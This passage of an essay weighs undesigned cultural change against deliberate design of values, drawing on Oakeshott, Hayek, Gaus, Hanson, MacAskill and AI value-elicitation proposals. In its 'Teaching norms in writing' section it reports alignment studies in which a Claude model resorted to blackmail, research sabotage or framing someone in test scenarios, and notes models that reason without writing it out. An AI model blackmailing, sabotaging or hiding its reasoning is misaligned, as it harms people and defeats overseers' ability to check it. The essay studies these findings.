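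They don't think writing values down as plain text is enough either. If a model is told to be helpful and then asked for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction is compatible with giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas. Values written as text can also include slogans, such as "Family Values" or "Abolish the Police", which may express a considered view or only loyalty to a side.

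As an alternative, they propose thick models of value, which record why a person holds a value and how it relates to other values. The best-developed example is moral graph elicitation, from an earlier study by Klingefjord and colleagues. An AI interviewer asked people how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some began with an answer like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible." The interviewer then asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply. On reflection, people with that view mentioned considerations such as whether the girl could talk to mentors with more experience of life, or could connect her choice to her own faith and conscience. The method counts these considerations as the values.

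Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one value to another would become wiser in that situation. These judgments link the values into a graph, and an algorithm finds the values that people collectively regard as wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

This result is impressive for so divisive a subject, and it shows that a convened process can find more than rankings and slogans. But people can agree that a procedure was fair and still be wrong. If Athenian citizens had built such a graph without asking their slaves, it might well have placed a kind master above a cruel one and left out the option of not owning slaves. An AI interviewer can also lead people towards its own suggestions, a worry that Edelman and colleagues raise about long conversations with AI in general.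 They also describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

The Cosmos Institute essay objects to a related plan by Klingefjord and Edelman, in which AI intermediaries would pay companies according to how much they had benefited their customers. The intermediary would use "a system's approximation of a person's approximation of what constitutes human flourishing", which few people would ever inspect. This is a good reason to let people see and challenge such a model, but a weaker reason to prefer prices, which don't measure flourishing at all. Custom offers no complete measure of it either, so this fourth reply counts as much against undesigned change as against convened reflection.

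Koralus, who also co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*, would rather have AI ask questions than collect answers. His model is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student has faced the main questions about a subject but doesn't try to win the student over. The student should reach a judgment that would hold up under those questions. Someone in a hurry who orders whatever a delivery app labels most popular, for fear of missing out, has probably not made such a judgment, because that fear would not hold up under much thought. Communities would build and revise their own sets of questions, which Koralus calls inquiry complexes. Users would own their AI tutors and choose among competing ones.

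This would spread reflection across millions of people without anyone gathering their conclusions, and a follower of Hayek could welcome it. But as Koralus acknowledges, a tutor's views affect which questions come up. Chatbots can shift people's opinions in long discussions, so a tutor that never argued for anything could still have a large influence. Competition among tutors would limit this influence only if the tutors differed, and Koralus notes elsewhere that systems trained on the same data tend to share weaknesses.

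### Teaching norms in writing

Companies that train AI models are now partly testing Oakeshott's claim that a written morality is a poor substitute for a practice. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which gives reasons for the conduct it asks for, whereas an earlier version mostly listed principles. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss how the company uses the 20,000-word document when training Claude on examples and when rewarding good answers. Anthropic concedes in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

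*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of teaching such norms. The researchers put an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. The model did so 22 per cent of the time. They then trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations, and the rate fell only to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

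In another set of examples, a user faced a dilemma and the AI, which faced no temptation itself, gave thoughtful advice in line with the constitution. This set worked as well as the best of the others with about a twenty-eighth of the material, and the model also behaved better on a separate, broader assessment. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution more closely, the rate was 19 per cent. In a further experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

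Imitation alone did rather badly here, and stated reasons helped a great deal. Oakeshott, by contrast, thought people learned morals best by imitation, as they learn a language. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models that learned from identical examples could come to hold different values if they had first been trained on documents about different written principles. This suggests that imitation alone did badly because a learner can draw many lessons from the same examples, and that stated reasons helped by indicating which one to draw.

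He could still answer that Claude had learned from an enormous amount of human writing before it read anything about the constitution, and that this writing was full of people behaving well and badly and commenting on each other's conduct. Claude was like a trained cook who receives a new recipe. The experiments show that written reasons can improve the conduct of a learner who already has a great deal of practice, but not that a text could replace the practice. They also mostly measure whether a model avoids gross misconduct such as blackmail, which nobody disputes is wrong. A model could pass all of these tests without knowing how to tell a friend an unwelcome truth.

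Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AI had effects only in settings similar to those in the documents, and that these effects tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad AIs. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived later training, so the outcome may depend on the documents, the model or both. They also warn that a model might memorise the constitution without acting on it, as people sometimes do with scripture.

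Seven months after that study, Lindsey (2026) wrote *Interpretability team priorities update* on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models. He said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since the earlier study describes particular methods that worked on particular tests. But the later admission deserves considerable weight, because both accounts come from the same company, which has strong reason to want its constitution to work.

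All of this concerns passing norms on. Anthropic decided what its constitution should say, but a commission trying to record a tradition would first have to find out what the tradition contains. If it relied on AI for that, it would also need to check what the AI had learned, which is getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Such a system might therefore give the commission sound verdicts about what a village's customs require but leave out part of its reasoning when explaining them, much as the cooks did when they explained the ash.

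## Protecting an undesigned process by design

Oakeshott disliked the form of Hayek's attack on economic planning in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). FEE's *Michael Oakeshott on Rationalism in Politics* (2009) quotes Oakeshott's remark that "a plan to resist all planning" may be better than its opposite but "belongs to the same style of politics". This is a problem for anyone who thinks that undesigned change used to work and, as Hanson argues, no longer does. They can accept whatever comes or try to restore the conditions under which selection worked, but restoring them takes a plan.

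Hayek thought resisting change was not enough. VoegelinView's *Hayek and Oakeshott on Rationalism*, an essay that sides with Oakeshott, quotes his complaint that conservatives can slow a society down but cannot offer it another direction. The essay replies that a tradition's intimations do suggest new directions. That may be true while the tradition is in good order, but if norms have drifted for a century without correction, the hints people find in them have presumably drifted too.

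### Hayek's model constitution

In the third volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek proposes a constitution with two elected assemblies. One would run the government and its services, and the other would only make the general rules that everybody has to obey. Citizens would vote for the second assembly once in their lives, in the year they turned 45, and would choose from people their own age. Members would serve for fifteen years, could not stand again, and would then move to a secure post such as lay judge, so they would have little reason to please a party.

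These lawmakers could coerce people only through universal rules that covered an unknown number of future cases and did not target particular people or groups. They would start from the existing law, including principles that past judgments had relied on but nobody had yet put into words. Hayek said he did not want countries with firm constitutional traditions to adopt the scheme. He meant it partly for new democracies that had copied Western institutions without the unwritten beliefs that made them work. He thought these countries would have to spell out many of those beliefs, which Oakeshott would have doubted anyone could do.

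VoegelinView also quotes a critic, Rowland, who thought Hayek contradicted himself by praising institutions that evolved and then designing one. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because Hayek had already conceded that people could deliberately make every rule of a spontaneous order. But he cannot support his design with his usual evidence, the success of groups that have lived under a rule. The nearest precedent he offers for his second assembly is a body in ancient Athens that alone could change the fundamental law, and he has to defend the rest of the scheme by argument, as a constructivist would.

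### Conditions and outcomes

The usual defence of such plans is that a government can design general conditions and leave the outcome to everyone else, as it does with the highway code. This is a good defence, but the form of a rule doesn't show whether it only sets general conditions or also decides the outcome. "Nobody may sell farmland to an outsider" is as universal as any rule of the road, but as national law it would shape how millions of families live, and no village could try something else.

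Policies differ in how much their designers have to know. A government that protects every adult's right to leave a community doesn't need to know which community lives best. One that taxes childless couples to raise the birth rate has to be right that the rate should rise and right about how couples will respond. A government that only wants more variety among cultures doesn't need to know which culture is best, but it does need to know how much variety selection requires, which nobody has measured.

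Protecting the right to leave influences which communities succeed, even if the designer doesn't choose among them. The right favours communities that people enjoy living in over those that ask a lot of their members, whatever the merits of each.

### Gaus and the scale of government

In his last book, *The Open Society and Its Complexities* (2021), the philosopher Gerald Gaus examined how much anyone can govern an open society, one whose central norms leave people free to pursue many different ends. In a passage quoted by Cafe Hayek (2022), Gaus finds three unsettling claims in Hayek: that such a society conflicts with people's deepest moral intuitions, that they can no longer understand or justify its rules, and that it "has evolved beyond our governance". If the last claim were wholly true, nobody could correct undesigned change. According to the bookseller Tertulia's description, Gaus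 thought that Hayek had identified real problems but underestimated what human morality can do about them.

According to the contents list at Schweitzer Online, Gaus considers government at several scales, from control of the whole society, through policy for single sectors, to self-governance "from the bottom up", which he presents as a way to simplify the problem. Local rules may be easier to test. Villagers who limit the number of nets on their lake can see next year whether the catch improves, and change the limit if it doesn't. A government that wants to make a whole nation more trusting has only one nation to observe and may wait decades for a result.

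Gaus (2018) also argued that a shared moral order can arise from moral diversity, so a theorist need not start by assuming that everyone has the same outlook. Differences can help a new rule spread. Suppose each of a hundred households will adopt a rule once enough others have. The first will adopt it alone, the second needs one other household to have adopted it, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. The first household's adoption is enough for the second, and eventually all hundred follow. If every household needed fifty others to go first, none would adopt the rule.

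The process is fragile. If the household that needed one other to change first had needed two, the change would have stopped after a single household. The process also works as well for a cruel rule as for a kind one. The example therefore supports Gaus's claim that people can reach a common rule without a director, but it doesn't show which rule they will reach.

Gaus therefore needs a limit on what self-governance can produce. In *What Might Democratic Self-Governance in a Complex Social World Look Like?* (2019), he argues that self-governance only works within the principles of a liberal order, meaning rights and duties that hold whatever goals people pursue. Courts and governments would have to enforce these, including against parents who bind their daughters' feet with their neighbours' full approval. Enforcing such principles takes much less knowledge than steering a culture, though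 someone still has to decide what the rights are. The approach also leaves out dangers that reach beyond any one lake or village. Even if every place had good local government, one group could still launch probes that nobody can recall.

### A quilt of communities

*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large quilt of many colours. The paper rejects the Axiom of Rational Convergence, its name for the assumption that rational people with enough time, information and freedom would eventually agree. It compares this axiom to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace and still have a consistent geometry. In the paper's account, disagreement is permanent, and conventions, courts and negotiation allow groups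 with different norms to live together.

The paper applies this to AI by proposing that systems take account of the setting they are used in, let communities adjust the norms they follow, keep learning from approval and disapproval, and be overseen by several overlapping authorities, from users to regulators. One company could still supply a base model with fundamental safeguards for others to adapt. The plan would reduce the danger that a single developer's values make all communities more alike, and constant learning would help the systems keep up with changes in their users' values.

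The proposal by Leibo and colleagues requires little of the knowledge that Hayek thought nobody could have, because each community supplies its own norms. The exception is the safeguards, which a company writes. Leibo and colleagues argue that supposedly neutral principles always bring in assumptions from some particular tradition. If they are right, the company puts some of its own tradition into every community's AI.

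Their argument that disagreement will be permanent is weaker than their argument for planning around it. They note that disagreements persist among well-educated, well-informed people, but this evidence covers only decades, while MacAskill once imagined thousands of years. The wide rejection of slavery also shows that people can come to agree on something important. They also doubt that people will agree on matters of fact, partly because of research on practices that work although nobody knows why. But scientists did find out what wood ash does to maize, and people from any culture can check the result.

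Deciding what to tolerate is also difficult. Leibo and colleagues accept that order sometimes rests on coercion, and give the example of the American government enforcing school desegregation. But a segregated town was also a community with its own norms, and leaving its schools alone might well have kept the peace better, so the case for intervening had to rest on something other than managing conflict. They also allow for widely held condemnations of extreme acts such as war crimes, which they defend as protecting coexistence. That defence does not clearly extend to condemning slavery, since ancient cities coexisted for centuries while all of them kept slaves.

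Advocates of letting values change without design want no single group to become strong enough to threaten the rest. Preventing this would take an authority or alliance able to restrain the largest group. They acknowledge that joint efforts against human extinction may never start if each group waits for the others, and may fail later if some groups benefit without contributing. They describe these problems well but leave them largely unsolved.

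### Hanson's repairs

Hanson wants to repair selection itself. In *3 Levels of Culture Fixes*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he considers reversing particular trends, changing the conditions under which cultures evolve, and handing the problem to a better form of government. The changes in conditions include a return to premodern poverty or war, much slower growth, markets in nearly everything including law and marriage, and a world split into dozens of insular cultures that trade but have little other contact. The first two would bring back parts of the old process that nobody should want, and people who answered his polls preferred the last two.

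Splitting up the world is an extreme form of deep multiculturalism. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson complains that people who say they like many cultures usually mean food, clothes and holidays, and don't want different values about gender, family or religion. In Nothing Human's *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he suggests that society could pay for more cults, since very few become lasting communities like the Amish. Nobody would have to know in advance which cults had the right norms.

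They would have to stay different, though. Suppose a small community lives beside a large mainstream culture, and in each generation some of its children take on mainstream values, stay at home and pass them on. The average difference between the two then shrinks by the same share each time:

| Children who take on mainstream values and stay | Difference left after ten generations |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
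| 1 in 10 | 35% |
| 1 in 4 | 6% |

The numbers are invented, but they suggest why Hanson thinks such groups have to be insular. He says the Amish do without cars because a horse and buggy keeps them from travelling far.

If some children left, the community would stay as distinct as before. When one in ten leaves, the rest need to have about 11 per cent more children to keep the community the same size. A right to leave is therefore compatible with deep variety, and it makes a community's survival better evidence that its norms are good. A community that kept its children ignorant of every other way of life would add variety, but its survival would be poor evidence for its norms.

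A commenter on Overcoming Bias doubts that modern states would tolerate much diversity in how people treat each other. States sometimes have good reason not to, since a subsidy for cults would also fund abusive ones. In a more recent post there, Hanson sets aside fragmentation and social collapse as terrible or infeasible, and says the most promising repairs would replace accidental selection with "deliberate steering".

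Hanson's favourite way to steer culture is futarchy, in which people agree on a measure of success and traders bet on what it will be with and without a proposed policy. The government adopts the policy if the traders expect a better result with it. Overcoming Bias' *Culture-Guiding Futarchy* proposes giving perhaps 30 per cent of the measure to a distant goal that people could treat as sacred, such as a million people living in space as soon as possible. The rest would cover ordinary goods like peace, income and leisure. Hanson thinks a collapse of civilisation would delay the distant goal, so a government pursuing it would have to prevent the collapse.

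Suppose traders expect a policy to raise the score for space by 15 points and lower the score for ordinary goods by 5. With a 30 per cent weight on space, the total changes by 0.3 × 15 − 0.7 × 5 = +1, and the policy goes ahead. With 20 per cent, the total changes by −1, and it doesn't, so the choice of weights can decide the outcome. Hanson would use test markets to find weights likely to prevent a collapse, but people first have to agree how much preventing it is worth. The distant goal may also be a bad guide, because if machines did most of the work, a million people might live in space while the culture that sent them kept drifting.

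Futarchy also needs much of the knowledge that Hayek thought nobody had. Hanson admits that even the best experts have little idea how policy could change a culture enough to prevent a collapse, and markets can only combine what traders already know. He would therefore start with companies, using markets that link share prices to measures of company culture and to managers' decisions. That seems worth trying, since he reports that two-thirds of attempts to change company cultures fail. But companies are numerous and their share prices move every day, so by his own argument about the limits of reason, success with them would be rather weak evidence that markets could guide the marriage norms of a whole civilisation.

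Hanson says a government that ran a futarchy would have to push people towards new norms, perhaps through taxes or films, and he accepts that this is less libertarian than most people in the West would like. He trusts a futarchy's market more than he trusts a committee. But one authority would still be steering everyone's values by one measure, which is very close to what Hayek wanted to prevent.

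### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of viatopia. His essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) defines this as an intermediate stage from which society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. He contrasts it with utopianism, which aims at an ideal society, and with solving urgent problems one at a time, which he thinks won't be enough if AI far more capable than people brings many huge problems at once.

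MacAskill gives his reason for not leaving the future alone in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025). If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the century, and a surviving humanity would achieve 10 per cent of the best feasible value, the expected value is 8 per cent. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 per cent, whereas making the future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain 36 times as large. But this comparison depends mostly on the 10 per cent figure, which nobody can estimate without some view of what the best future would contain.

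The essay lists things that would help a society whatever its aims, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and very low risk of catastrophe. Most of these are general conditions in Hayek's sense, and he wanted several of them himself. The Amish would decline some technology, so the list is not quite neutral. MacAskill also wants many futures to remain open, which fits well with undesigned change.

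Other items on his list go further. He wants to organise public deliberation so that better arguments win over time. Designers can do part of this without judging the arguments, for example by protecting critics and publishing evidence, but to tell whether it was working they would have to know which arguments were better. He also wants the new structures to be hard to overturn, as Hayek wanted his constitution to be. In both cases, this would make design mistakes harder to correct.

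It is also unclear how anyone would recognise viatopia. MacAskill compares humanity to a teenager who has no career in mind but knows that a good education will help. People know this because they have watched many teenagers grow up, but nobody has watched other civilisations develop. The comparison is a decent argument for wealth, peace and open options, which have helped many societies, but it doesn't show that a particular way of making collective decisions leads to the best future. MacAskill calls his list provisional and does not say who would enforce it.

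### Many bodies with no final say

One intermediate position that would keep many futures open is to let many bodies reflect on values and make proposals, without giving any of them the power to settle anything. Citizens' assemblies, religious councils and universities could each study how people ought to live, publish their conclusions and dissents, and recommend trials. Villages could act on these recommendations or ignore them. For example, one village might read what three assemblies had said about selling land, let families lease it for five years, and report what happened.

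Having many such bodies would be useful only if they were independent. If a hundred assemblies consulted the same AI adviser, their agreement would be little more evidence than the adviser's opinion alone, just as later generations that only copy the first add nothing to its judgment.

Someone would also have to stop any single body from taking the power to settle questions, and prevent irreversible acts while discussion continued. Oakeshott could fairly say that this is also a plan, but it can be a limited one. Hayek thought that new supranational institutions should, for a long time, only restrain governments from harming other countries, with no power to order them to do particular things. A ban on launching probes that can't be called back would fit within this limit, if launching them counts as harming others.

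It is harder to say how the ban should end. Suppose it lapses unless countries renew it every 25 years, and each renewal has a 90 per cent chance of passing. The ban then has about a 43 per cent chance (0.9⁸) of getting through eight renewals, which would take two centuries. If it instead lasts until a large majority votes to lift it, a minority could keep it forever, as Hanson feared would happen with the long reflection. People who fear permanent stagnation should prefer the renewal rule, and people who think a premature launch would be a disaster should prefer the majority vote.

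A Burkean would probably accept the ban, since it protects the estate for later generations, but would dislike constant proposals that reopen questions habit had settled. Children who grow up hearing a hundred assemblies dispute what they owe their parents might never form a settled habit. This worry has some force, although churches, newspapers and the internet already expose children to such disputes. The Burkean could add that assembly members would seldom have to live with a failed trial, which seems a good reason to let the people who would live with it decide whether to begin.

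A Hayekian would object first to convening an advisory assembly at all. Assemblies attract people who like discussion, whereas Hayek thought new ideas came largely from people doing things in new ways. An assembly's advice can also become binding in practice. If a government gives grants only to villages that follow the assembly's recommendations, the assembly has settled the question without any formal authority. This may be the most practical danger of an advisory assembly, because it could happen gradually and with good intentions. A rule against tying money to recommendations would help, but an assembly with enough prestige could still get its way.

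Supporters of the long reflection would object that nothing ever gets decided under this arrangement. Chinese scholars who condemned foot-binding could propose change but had no power to decide the matter, and they achieved very little for most of the nineteenth century. Questions about settling space may also need one answer for everybody. If no institution can give that answer, either the ban continues or the first group to launch decides for the rest. A defender can reply that families eventually gave up foot-binding through voluntary pledges, and that slow adoption gives people time to notice a mistake and turn back. But the old norm keeps harming people while a good proposal slowly spreads, and those people may have had no say in choosing such a cautious arrangement.
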